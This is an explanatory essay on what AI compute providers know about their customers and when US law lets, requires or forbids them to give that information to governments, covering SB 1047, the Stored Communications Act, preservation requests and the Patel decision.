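# When compute providers may, must and must not give customer information to governments

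## What compute providers know about their customers, and why governments ask

Compute providers rent out computing power. Some are general cloud firms, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Others, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, specialise in the chips that train and run AI models. Providers' records show who is using large amounts of computing power and how much they use, which is information governments struggle to get elsewhere. A provider may legally keep most of this information, and is barred from volunteering some of it to governments. It must hand over information when an official presents the right legal document, and in a few situations must report it without being asked.

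*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines "compute provider" broadly, including firms such as Meta that run their own data centres mainly for themselves. The broad definition is meant to stop developers from escaping oversight by calling their use internal. Rules about customer information matter most in the narrower case where one company holds information about another.

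### Renting chips for a training run

Compute providers usually sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents computing, storage and networking and runs its own software on them. An AI developer may rent chips for a training run, the computation that produces a model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications involved.

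In 2023 a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, according to *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023). Customers generally can't place an order this large anonymously with a credit card. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly and need fast links, so providers often design a cluster for one customer. The customer then loads its code and data and starts the job, and the provider bills by the chip-hour.

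The provider also has to keep the machines working. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model, and most of the unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta used its own clusters, but anyone who runs thousands of chips for a paying customer has the same reason to watch power, temperature and network traffic closely.

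### What the provider sees, and what it can work out

Heim and colleagues compared the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. The table follows their findings.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Names, billing address, bank and card details, tax identifiers, IP addresses | Yes, though a customer can falsify much of it |
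| Order and usage | Type and number of chips, network set-up, hours of use | Yes, and a customer can hardly falsify it |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| Machine readings | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model weights | Normally no |

The most reliable entries in a provider's customer records are those used for billing. A shell company can lie about who owns it, but it cannot make a rental of 20,000 chips appear in the provider's accounts as 200.

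From these readings, a provider can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one for users, which is called inference. According to Heim and Egan, training uses a large number of tightly linked chips, sends little traffic outside the cluster, and produces regular bursts of communication as the chips share updates. Inference sends a steady stream of data to many different addresses, and its activity drops at night.

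Software can do this sorting too. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, told training from other work with 98% accuracy using only the chips' built-in readings, such as power, temperature and utilisation. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used power draw alone to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, though on a single chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that power readings cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a laboratory probe to the chip's power supply and sampled it ten million times a second, while the other paper's claim concerns the sustained high load of a large job.

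Accuracy in the high nineties may still be too low for some purposes. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate could be prohibitive if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They propose first filtering customers by how many chips they rent. Very few rent enough for a frontier training run, and the provider can ask those few what they are doing.

### How much computation: a worked example

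Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100-class chips for 90 days. The H100 is the NVIDIA chip on which Meta trained Llama 3. Assume each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second and the job achieves 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of this peak goes into the model's arithmetic. Much of the rest is lost while chips wait for data and for other chips.

- 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.776 × 10^6 seconds
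- 20,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second = 2 × 10^19 operations per second at peak
- 40% of that peak = 8 × 10^18 operations per second
- 8 × 10^18 × 7.776 × 10^6 = about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The advertised speed of an H100 chip is twice its peak speed in ordinary "dense" arithmetic. The speeds in the H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some values that are zero, and according to a note they halve without it. NVIDIA now lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, so the dense peak is about 989 trillion. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, uses that figure for its own H100s. With 989 trillion, the example comes to 6.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The advertised figure would give 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly place the customer above the 10^26 threshold at which a US executive order required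 developers to report until January 2025.

Forty per cent is a fair assumption for a run like this one. Meta reached 38–43% on up to 16,000 H100s, in a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Egan also assumed 40%, and calculated that 10^26 operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s, or 2.88 million chip-days. The example has 1.8 million chip-days, five-eighths as many, which again gives about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

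But utilisation varies a lot. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56% on a small cluster of 128 H100s, and at that rate the example would reach about 8.7 × 10^25 operations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 18–21% for pretraining on the newer B300 chip, which has a dense peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. A provider that assumed 40% for that pretraining would overstate the computation roughly twofold. The type of chip matters as much as the number, because at equal utilisation about 8,800 B300s would do the work of the example's 20,000 H100s.

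A provider can firmly establish only a maximum from the billing records. The customer in the example could have performed at most 1.6 × 10^26 operations in BF16, assuming 100% utilisation, which no real run achieves. An eight-bit format would double that maximum, and Heim and colleagues note that providers seldom track an individual customer's number formats. The total also doesn't show whether there was one big run. The customer might have trained six smaller models, or spent half the time serving users.

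A developer is much better placed than its provider to work out how much compute a training run used. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The provider does not normally know either number, so it has to estimate the total another way.

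The provider will certainly notice the customer, though. The rental comes to 43.2 million chip-hours, or $216 million at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023. The chips alone can draw 14 megawatts, at up to 700 watts each.

### What the provider normally cannot see

Lawyers and engineers both separate *content* from *customer records*. Content is what the customer stores or computes, including data, code, messages and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Customer records are other facts about the customer, such as its name, payment details, IP addresses, chips rented and hours used.

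Compute providers generally promise in their terms not to look at customer data without permission, except to keep the service running or when legally compelled. Internal audits check which employees have had access. A provider that manages the software that the customer's own software runs on may still be technically able to look.

Confidential computing replaces much of that promise with hardware. The processor contains a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that protects code and data from outside inspection even while the chip is processing them. NVIDIA describes the H100 as the first AI accelerator with this feature. Some providers offer such services so that they cannot observe what a customer is doing, and Heim and colleagues suggest that this could put sensitive data beyond the reach of a government order to the provider. The protection covers only the sealed computation,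 so a copy of the weights that the customer leaves unencrypted in ordinary storage is as exposed as before. The provider also still knows which chips it allotted, to whom, and for how long, because it needs this information for billing.

The same hardware might eventually let a customer prove a single fact, for example that it did not train on a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had not yet fully validated this in production.

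Each provider also sees only its own customers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, and none sees chips that a developer owns and houses itself. A customer that split the example's 20,000 chips equally among four providers would look to each like a 5,000-chip customer.

### Why governments want the information

Export controls are one reason governments ask. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that Chinese firms could rent the chips they were unable to buy, with no formal oversight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers the controls, has since issued a rule whose stated aim is to stop companies getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, *BIS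 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and its application depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A provider cannot establish that from the name on an invoice alone. Sanctions, which prohibit dealings with listed people, companies and governments, create a similar need to know who is behind an account.

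Criminal investigators usually start with a known incident and work back to one customer, so they want more specific information. If someone launches an attack from a rented machine, the payment details and login addresses may be the only link between the account and a person.

Governments also want to know who is training the most powerful models, whether or not anyone has done anything wrong. Without another source, they depend on what developers choose to tell them. A provider's record of the chip-hours a customer used offers a partial check. Egan and Heim therefore proposed that providers adopt know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those in banking and verify the identity and ownership of customers that rent more than a set amount of computing. They saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off rented access at any time, but an exported chip cannot be taken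 back.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the objection that KYC checks clash with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues answer that frontier training involves a handful of large corporations, and that privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. That answer works well for a customer with 20,000 chips, even though its account file will name some employees. It does not work for checks on every foreign account holder, however small, which the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. Heim and colleagues left that scheme out of their argument.

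### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* has shaped much of this debate because it divides oversight into four roles for compute providers. As a *securer*, a provider keeps customers' model weights from being stolen by protecting its data centres and networks. As a *record keeper*, it retains information about customers and how they use its compute. As a *verifier*, it checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their usage matches what they have declared. As an *enforcer*, it restricts or cuts off customers that break the rules.

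Some of these jobs are much more burdensome than others. Providers already do most of the record keeping for their own billing. Enforcement would have a private company halt another company's work on the state's behalf, and Heim and colleagues accept that the US government would need new legal powers to require it. They also concede that providers have a motive to help conceal violations if they develop models themselves or have a close financial partnership with a developer.

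The four roles do not include reporting to the government, so a provider can be a record keeper without sending the government anything. The paper argues that in many cases providers should hold information internally and release it only "in response to existing legal authorities", although regulators might require proactive reports of large training runs.

### Three routes to a government

When customer information does reach a government lawfully, it generally travels by one of three routes. (The Stored Communications Act, a US statute of 1986, closes off much of what would otherwise be a fourth, the voluntary tip.)

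In *disclosure on demand*, an official seeks information about a particular customer by serving the provider with legal process, a formal demand such as a subpoena, court order or warrant. The provider then hands over what the document lawfully covers. If prosecutors suspected the customer in the example of fraud, they could seek its payment records this way.

An *event-triggered report* starts with something the provider has done or discovered. For example, if a provider learns that a sanctioned company owns a customer and blocks the customer's property as the law requires, it must report the blocking even if no one asks. Heim and colleagues group sanctions violations and warrants together as existing legal authorities, but with sanctions the provider has to recognise the event itself.

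The provider or the developer must file a *threshold report* when an activity passes a set size, even if there is no suspect or incident. If the threshold were 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the customer in the example would probably be over it. If it were 10^26 FLOP, the provider's best estimate would be below the threshold and its upper bound above it, so only the customer could say whether the run had passed it.

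## Keeping records without reporting them

A recordkeeping duty requires a company to keep specified information for a set time, in a form it can produce later. The company gives the information to the government only when an official with the right authority asks for it. Hotels in many cities keep guest registers this way. A compute provider already counts chip-hours for billing, but without a legal duty it may delete the count when it no longer needs it.

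Other duties require more of a provider than keeping records. In the worked example, the customer has 20,000 chips for 90 days. Under a duty to keep records, the provider keeps the contract, the payment details and the hours used. Under a duty to report, it sends some of this to an agency without waiting for a request. Under a duty to verify, it would have to check whether the information is true, perhaps by tracing who owns the customer or by comparing the hours billed with the training run the customer described. Under a duty to monitor, it would have to watch the job as it runs, for example by checking network traffic for signs that a customer who declared inference is really training a model.

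Heim and colleagues suggest that spot checks may be enough for less risky customers, with continuous monitoring for riskier ones. A duty to verify can also make a provider responsible for a customer's lie. If a customer gives a false name and the provider records it, the provider has complied with a duty that only requires recordkeeping, but may have broken a duty to verify.

### What the file would contain

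A useful file on a large customer would show who signed the contract, who owns the company, how it paid, which chips it rented and when, and the IP addresses its staff logged in from. The provider already has most of this, but is less likely to know the customer's ultimate owner and stated purpose. Readings from individual machines are a harder case because, as Heim and colleagues note, analysing some of these readings could expose details of the customer's data.

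Providers now set their own retention periods according to how sensitive a record is and what business or legal use they have for it. The periods required by law vary widely. Los Angeles has required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days, while US sanctions rules require ten years for the transactions they cover.

The file is safer when fewer people can open it. Billing staff need the hours and engineers need the cluster readings, but neither group needs to know who ultimately owns the customer. Heim and colleagues propose a similar division for regulators, who could see high-level usage figures on request, while the detailed file would stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings required its disclosure. Providers are currently less strict and pass some customer records to other companies, for purposes that include fraud prevention and marketing.

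### What records make possible later

Suppose a model causes serious damage two years after its training. The developer may have dissolved by then, or may never have kept proper records. The provider's records can still link a block of chips to a company, a bank account and a set of login addresses. This gives investigators a starting point, although it cannot prove that the harmful model was trained on those chips, because the provider normally never saw the weights.

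The records a provider keeps also limit what investigators can obtain with a subpoena or warrant. The Stored Communications Act's section on compelled disclosure, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* in the U.S. Code, lets investigators use a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address, session times, length of service, assigned network addresses and means of payment. If the provider deleted its login addresses last month, investigators may get little from a valid subpoena for them.

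The customer may also want the file kept. If a regulator later suspected the example customer of an undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP, the billing records alone could not rule this out, because the hours billed could have supplied more compute than that. A description of the planned work, filed at the time and consistent with those hours, would help the customer show that it had trained several smaller models instead.

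### The compute-cluster clause of SB 1047

California nearly enacted a duty of this kind. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section applied to anyone who operated a computing cluster and covered both American and foreign customers.

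To count as a computing cluster, a set of machines needed links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". Until 2027 this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

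These definitions produce an odd result for the example customer. A free-standing cluster of 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation passes 10^26 operations in about 145 days, yet its operator would have had no obligations under this section because the cluster falls well short of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s in dense BF16 arithmetic, or about 50,500 in an eight-bit format. The bill did not specify a format, but the cluster falls short in both.

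If the 20,000 chips were part of a much larger linked cluster, the section could apply, depending on what "sufficient to train a covered model" means. The 90-day rental is big enough to train a covered model from scratch at the theoretical maximum, but not at 40% utilisation. It is big enough to fine-tune one in either case.

For customers above the line, the operator needed written procedures for obtaining or recording:

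- the customer's identity and its business purpose
- the means and source of payment, including card, account and transaction numbers or a cryptocurrency wallet address
- the email address and telephone details used to verify the customer's identity
- an assessment of whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- the IP addresses from which the customer gained access or administered the machines, with the date and time of each action.

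If a customer repeatedly used that much computing, the operator had to validate the identifying information and repeat the assessment before each use. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. The section combined recordkeeping with some verification and a means of enforcement, and a California Assembly committee analysis described these as "know your customer" requirements. But the operator had no standing duty to report its customers to the state.

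The list omits chip type and chip-hours. An operator would probably have needed both to make its assessment, and might have kept them in its record of that assessment. Still, the bill named the details that a dishonest customer can most easily falsify and left out these two, which such a customer can hardly falsify.

The retention rule was also vague. An operator had to maintain "appropriate records of actions taken under this section" for seven years and provide them to the state Attorney General "upon request". The bill did not define "appropriate", so an operator might have complied by keeping only a note that it had checked a customer's identity, or might have felt obliged to keep every card number and login for seven years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024), a digital-rights group, raised privacy concerns about an earlier draft with the same seven-year period, which would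 also have let a new Frontier Model Division request the records. The final bill gave that power to the Attorney General alone.

The words "upon request" set no conditions, so the Attorney General did not have to suspect anyone, go to a court or tell the customer. Federal law would probably have added some. Where the SCA applies, a government body can require a provider to disclose customer records only by the routes the statute lists, such as a subpoena, court order or warrant, and a request alone is generally not one of them. SB 1047 did not apply where federal law pre-empted it. The Attorney General could therefore probably have obtained an operator's written policies with a written request, but would have needed legal process for a customer's payment details.

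An operator that broke these rules faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. A $50,000 penalty is about 0.02% of the example rental's price, so the Attorney General's power to seek a court injunction would have mattered more.

### Freezing records before a court rules

Even without a general retention duty, investigators can stop a provider from deleting existing records. Under the SCA, when a government body asks, a provider must take "all necessary steps" to preserve records and other evidence in its possession while the government seeks a court order or other legal process. The provider must keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government renews the request. The request doesn't need a judge's approval, but investigators need legal process to see what the provider has preserved.

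A preservation request can save only the records a provider still has. Suppose someone launches an attack from a rented machine in January, investigators trace the machine in April, and the provider deletes login records after 60 days. A request in April would save the records from February onwards, but those from the attack would already be gone. A retention duty would have preserved the January records, but it would also have required the provider to keep the same records on every customer within its scope.

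Investigators often make these requests. The law professor Orin Kerr, writing on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, put the number in 2019 at about one account preserved for every 820 adults, usually without the user's knowledge. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes a case in which investigators demanded preservation of a man's emails and took nine months to return with a warrant, well beyond the two 90-day periods in the statute.

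*The Fourth Amendment Limits of Internet Content Preservation* (Kerr 2021) argues that many of these requests are unconstitutional. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. In Kerr's view, a provider that copies an account because the government told it to acts as the government's agent, and the copying is a seizure because the account holder loses control over what happens to the files. The government would then ordinarily need probable cause, meaning solid grounds to expect evidence of a crime, before sending the request. Kerr would still allow a short freeze while investigators draft a warrant application.

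The courts have mostly disagreed. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states held that preservation was not a seizure, because it didn't meaningfully interfere with the user's possession of the data and gave the government no access without further legal process. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) notes that the defendant argued the point in less than a page, and reports Kerr's worry that the ruling lets the government order a copy of everyone's account. In 2024 a federal court in Nevada ruled in *United States v. Dallmann* that Google was not a government agent when it preserved an account on request.

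In *Internet Preservation and the Fourth Amendment*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Kerr replies to *Dallmann* that a provider following a mandatory government instruction is plainly acting for the government. That seems right, since the statute leaves the provider no choice. The harder question is whether copying counts as a seizure, because the user keeps full access to the original.

Kerr's argument is about content, so how far it applies to compute providers depends on what they preserve. It would apply with some force to a stored copy of a model's weights, which the customer could no longer effectively delete. It hardly applies to billing records, which the provider made for its own purposes and the customer never controlled.

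### *Patel* and the right to object

A duty to retain records or a freeze on deleting them does not determine how the government can get access to them. The leading case on access, *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), concerns motels. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that required hotels to record each guest's name and address, vehicle, room, dates of stay and method of payment. Hotels had to keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. Refusing was a crime punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, and the police could arrest the operator on the spot.

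The Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four. It held that, unless there is consent, an emergency or a similar exception, a business must have a chance to contest the demand in front of a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing. This is called "precompliance review". The majority did not think it would burden the police much. An officer could issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, without probable cause, and the hotel could ask an administrative judge to quash it. An officer who feared that the operator would alter the register in the meantime could guard the register until the hearing.

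Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that unannounced spot checks kept the registers accurate, and that inspecting only the register was a small intrusion. The majority answered that police who needed surprise could still get a warrant without notifying the hotel.

The motels in *Patel* did not challenge the requirement to keep a register, and the majority deliberately did not rule on it, although people often cite the case as establishing that the state may require one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's case page, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, argues that sweeping collection and retention requirements raise Fourth Amendment issues of their own. A state that created a cloud register would therefore rely more on long practice in other industries than on a holding in *Patel*.

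Suppose California revived SB 1047's clause and the Attorney General requested the file on the example customer. If the state used a subpoena, and the provider could ask a judge to quash it before any penalty applied, the arrangement would closely match what the Court approved. A preservation request would serve the same purpose as the guard at the hotel desk, keeping the file intact until the dispute is resolved.

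The bill as written is a closer call. Unlike in Los Angeles, a provider that refused a request would not have faced arrest, and the Attorney General would have had to sue, so a judge would have heard the provider's objections before imposing any penalty. But a provider that lost would have been penalised for refusing, and the bill gave it no way to challenge the request before then. *Patel* does not clearly settle whether a hearing after refusal is enough. A legislature could avoid the problem by adding a sentence that provides for subpoenas and motions to quash. Many inspection programmes probably needed the same check after the ruling, according to SCOTUSblog, which covers the Court.

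The state would have difficulty arguing instead that cloud computing is a "closely regulated" industry, for which the Constitution allows inspections without a warrant or prior review. When the Court refused to add hotels to this category, despite the many rules that apply to them, it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Even in a closely regulated industry, an inspection programme must be certain and regular enough to limit officials' discretion, and inspection "upon request" is neither certain nor regular.

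*Patel* protects the hotel but not the guest, because the register is the hotel's property. A cloud customer would likewise depend on its provider to object, and a provider that sells to the same government may prefer not to. The law on the customer's own Fourth Amendment rights changed in June 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone location data even when Google holds it, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

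### The case against retention, and the replies

Keeping customer records creates a risk that someone will steal them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) raised this risk in 2024 when it opposed the US Commerce Department's proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers. It warned that the records would attract foreign adversaries, and that some foreign governments could demand them from providers or their resellers. It also warned that other countries might copy the rule and use it against dissidents and journalists. CCIA's members include large cloud companies that would have borne the cost of the rule, but the security argument does not depend on their motives.

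The usual reply is data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal information than the purpose needs. SB 1047 allowed an operator to require a corporate customer to supply company contact details instead of an individual's. This protects the employees of a large AI developer fairly well, but it does less to protect the developer. Even with the names removed, a log of where its administrators connect from, and when, would interest anyone hoping to steal its model weights.

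Another objection is that a provider has to verify every customer to be confident about which ones are not foreign. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of hosting and cloud companies, made this argument about the Commerce proposal and also disputed Commerce's estimate that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. A 2022 survey of global banks estimated that a single customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500.

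A size threshold would solve most of this. If the duty covers every customer above a certain amount of computing, as in SB 1047, the provider doesn't have to sort foreigners from Americans and can leave its small customers alone. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold for the same reason. The bank figures would then matter little, because even a $4,500 review costs only about 0.002% of a $216 million rental, though they remain a serious problem for a rule that covers someone renting a server for $20 a month.

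Thresholds help less with the complaint that identity checks don't work. The coalition cites a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which found that verifying foreign customers' identities would be unlikely to reduce abuse of American infrastructure. CCIA adds that attackers can use stolen identities or compromised accounts. Both objections concern cyberattacks, for which a few cheap machines may be enough. A stolen credit card wouldn't be enough to rent 20,000 chips, but a well-funded customer could still use a shell company or split its order among several providers. Heim and colleagues compare splitting to "structuring" in banking, where criminals break up a payment to avoid automatic reports. They recommend standard records that regulators can combine across providers, which would make splitting easier to detect but would also create a larger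 and more tempting collection of data.

Deleting records on a schedule limits what a thief could take and how the records could later be repurposed. SB 1047 set a minimum retention period of seven years but no maximum, so an operator could have complied by keeping everything forever. A better rule would set a minimum and a maximum for each kind of record. The customer's identity and chip-hours take up little space and may matter years later if a model causes harm. Login records are more sensitive, and a provider could delete them much sooner unless it had received a preservation request.

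## Why a provider may not simply volunteer customer records

With a few exceptions, Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act (SCA) forbids providers from volunteering customer records to a US government agency, however worrying the records look. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, argued in *NPRM on Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), its comment on the Commerce Department's proposed rules for cloud providers, that reporting customers to Commerce would violate the SCA. The group criticised the proposed recordkeeping duties on privacy grounds, but saw no conflict between those duties and the SCA.

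### What section 2702 prohibits

The Stored Communications Act (SCA), which appears in the U.S. Code as *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, applies to two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive messages, as an email company does. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services" through an electronic communications system, which includes the internet.

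One company can be both a communication service and a remote computing service. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) describes a case in which a court treated Facebook and MySpace as communication services for unopened messages and as remote computing services for opened ones. If the SCA applies to compute providers, it does so mainly because they are remote computing services.

A remote computing service may not knowingly divulge the contents of its customers' communications to anyone. It also may not knowingly divulge records about a customer to a "governmental entity", which means a federal, state or local government department or agency.

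The ban on divulging content applies only if the provider holds the material on the customer's behalf, and the material either arrived by electronic transmission or came from processing something that did. Model weights seem to meet these conditions, since the customer sends its code and data over a network and the training run turns them into weights. A dataset that the customer ships on hard drives fits less well. The provider must also hold the material "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services", although lawyers disagree about when this condition applies. In *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (2024), Pell and Salgado, both former federal prosecutors, count the data an organisation uploads to a rented cloud machine as content.

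The ban on divulging records has no such conditions and applies to any "record or other information pertaining to" a customer of the service, other than content. Pell and Salgado divide this information into basic subscriber information, such as a name, address or card number, and a catch-all category that most people call metadata. Chip-hours and power readings would belong in the catch-all category.

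It is unclear whether a provider may tell an agency that an unnamed customer has rented 20,000 chips. This might still be information "pertaining to" a customer, and so few companies rent on this scale that the number of chips and the rental dates might identify the customer.

### Why a rival may see what an agency may not

One exception in the SCA allows a provider to give customer records to "any person other than a governmental entity". Under the SCA, the provider in the worked example could tell a market analyst, a newspaper or a rival cloud company that a certain customer had rented 20,000 chips for 90 days, and could charge for the information, but it could not tell the Commerce Department, even for free.

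This makes more sense as a limit on the state than as a way to keep a customer's business secret. An agency can use a record to open an investigation or bring a case, and Congress wanted the agency to go through a legal process before getting it. According to Pell and Salgado, Congress also feared in 1986 that weak privacy protection would discourage people from using new computer services and companies from developing them.

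The exception could help providers catch customers that split their orders among several providers. The SCA would not stop those providers from comparing their records and discovering that they all served the same company, though their contracts or competition law might. The providers could not then report their discovery to Commerce without another exception.

The ban may also have a loophole, because it binds providers but not the private companies they pass records to. An agency might buy records from a data broker that the provider could not have given it. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) reports that the lawyer Jim Dempsey has a similar concern about phone location data and thinks the government should need a warrant to buy it. His proposal does not cover computing records. If a provider sold records to a broker knowing they would go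 straight to an agency, a court could well treat the sale as a disclosure to the government.

It is unclear whether the SCA lets a provider volunteer customer records to a foreign government. Foreign governments are not "governmental entities" as the SCA defines the term, so the exception for non-governmental recipients appears to allow it. But Congress later added a separate exception for records that a foreign government orders under an agreement with the United States, which would have been unnecessary if providers could already hand them over.

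### The exceptions

The text of section 2702 published by FindLaw has nine exceptions for content and seven for records. Most of them overlap.

| Ground for disclosure | Content | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Legal process, such as a subpoena, court order or warrant | Yes | Yes |
| Consent | Yes, from the sender, recipient or subscriber | Yes, from the customer or subscriber |
| Running the service, or protecting the provider's rights or property | Yes | Yes |
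| Emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury | Yes | Yes |
| Report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | Yes | Yes |
| Order from a foreign government that has a certified agreement with the US | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery to the recipient, or to a company that forwards the message | Yes | No separate exception |
| Material found by accident that appears to concern a crime | Yes, to law enforcement | No |
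| Recipient is not a US governmental entity | No | Yes |

Section 2702 does not require anyone to disclose anything. Each exception describes what a provider "may divulge", and any duty to disclose has to come from elsewhere, such as a separate federal law that requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material when they discover it. Foreign agreements are rare. The United States has them with the United Kingdom and Australia, and talks with the European Union and Canada have stalled, according to the lawyer Jen Daskal.

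The exception for accidental discoveries oddly does not cover customer records. If a technician repairing a customer's storage comes across plans for a fraud, the provider may give the plans to the police, but this exception does not let it add the customer's billing address. To disclose the address, the provider would need another exception, or the police would need to return with a subpoena.

Congress keeps some watch on emergency disclosures. Each year the Attorney General must report to the judiciary committees how many accounts the Justice Department received information about through these disclosures. When the disclosures included content and the department closed the case without bringing charges, the report must also summarise the grounds for disclosure.

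### Does renting out AI chips count?

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) binds a compute provider only if it is a remote computing service or an electronic communication service. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) argue that companies renting out raw computing appear to qualify. Salgado formerly handled law-enforcement requests at Google, and Litt was the top lawyer at the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. They point out that Commerce's definition of infrastructure as a service, a product providing "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", closely matches the SCA's "storage or processing services". The Center for Democracy & Technology says, slightly more cautiously, that such companies will "usually" qualify.

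A public cloud is the easiest case of a service offered to the public, because it sells storage and processing over the internet to anyone who accepts its terms and can pay. A 20,000-chip order may take weeks to negotiate, but that does not make the service private, just as a jeweller who sees customers only by appointment still sells to the public.

A *bare-metal* cluster consists of whole physical machines on which the customer installs its own operating system. The provider could argue that it leases equipment rather than providing a processing service. This argument is weak if the provider houses, powers, connects and repairs the machines, because the customer is still paying for remote processing, and the definition does not depend on who installs the operating system. The argument gets stronger as the provider does less. A landlord that supplies only floor space, electricity and cooling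 for chips the customer owns provides neither storage nor processing.

The hardest case is a data centre built for one tenant, because the records ban covers only services offered "to the public". According to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, the law's drafters thought public services needed stricter regulation than private ones. A company that builds a single site for one AI developer under a long lease arguably offers nothing to the public. Even if it also runs a public cloud, the ban protects a customer "of such service", meaning the public one, and the tenant of a separate private site may not be such a customer. The tenant could reply that the company would build a similar site for any developer with enough money. Both readings are plausible. Some of the largest training runs are likely to take place at sites like these, so protection may be least certain for the developers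 that governments most want to know about.

A reseller rents chips from a cloud company and rents them out to its own customers. A reseller that offers this service to the public is probably a remote computing service itself, and so may not volunteer its customers' records. The cloud company's position is less clear. Its customer is the reseller, so usage records for the reseller's account are protected, but the reseller can consent to their disclosure. The reseller could therefore let the cloud company tell the government about an AI developer's training run without the developer's agreement. A careful developer would address this in its contract with the reseller.

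### The California ruling on business use

A 2024 decision by the California Court of Appeal could take many more companies outside the SCA. A man charged with murdering his brother had subpoenaed Snap and Meta for the brother's social media messages, and the companies argued that the SCA prohibited disclosure. The court held that the SCA did not apply because both companies could access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes.

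Pell and Salgado call the reasoning unprecedented and object that nearly everything a company does has some profit motive. They also argue that the "solely" condition applies only if the customer has not given the provider permission to use content for other services, so that granting permission does not remove the protection. The wording allows this reading, but the condition would then rarely exclude anything.

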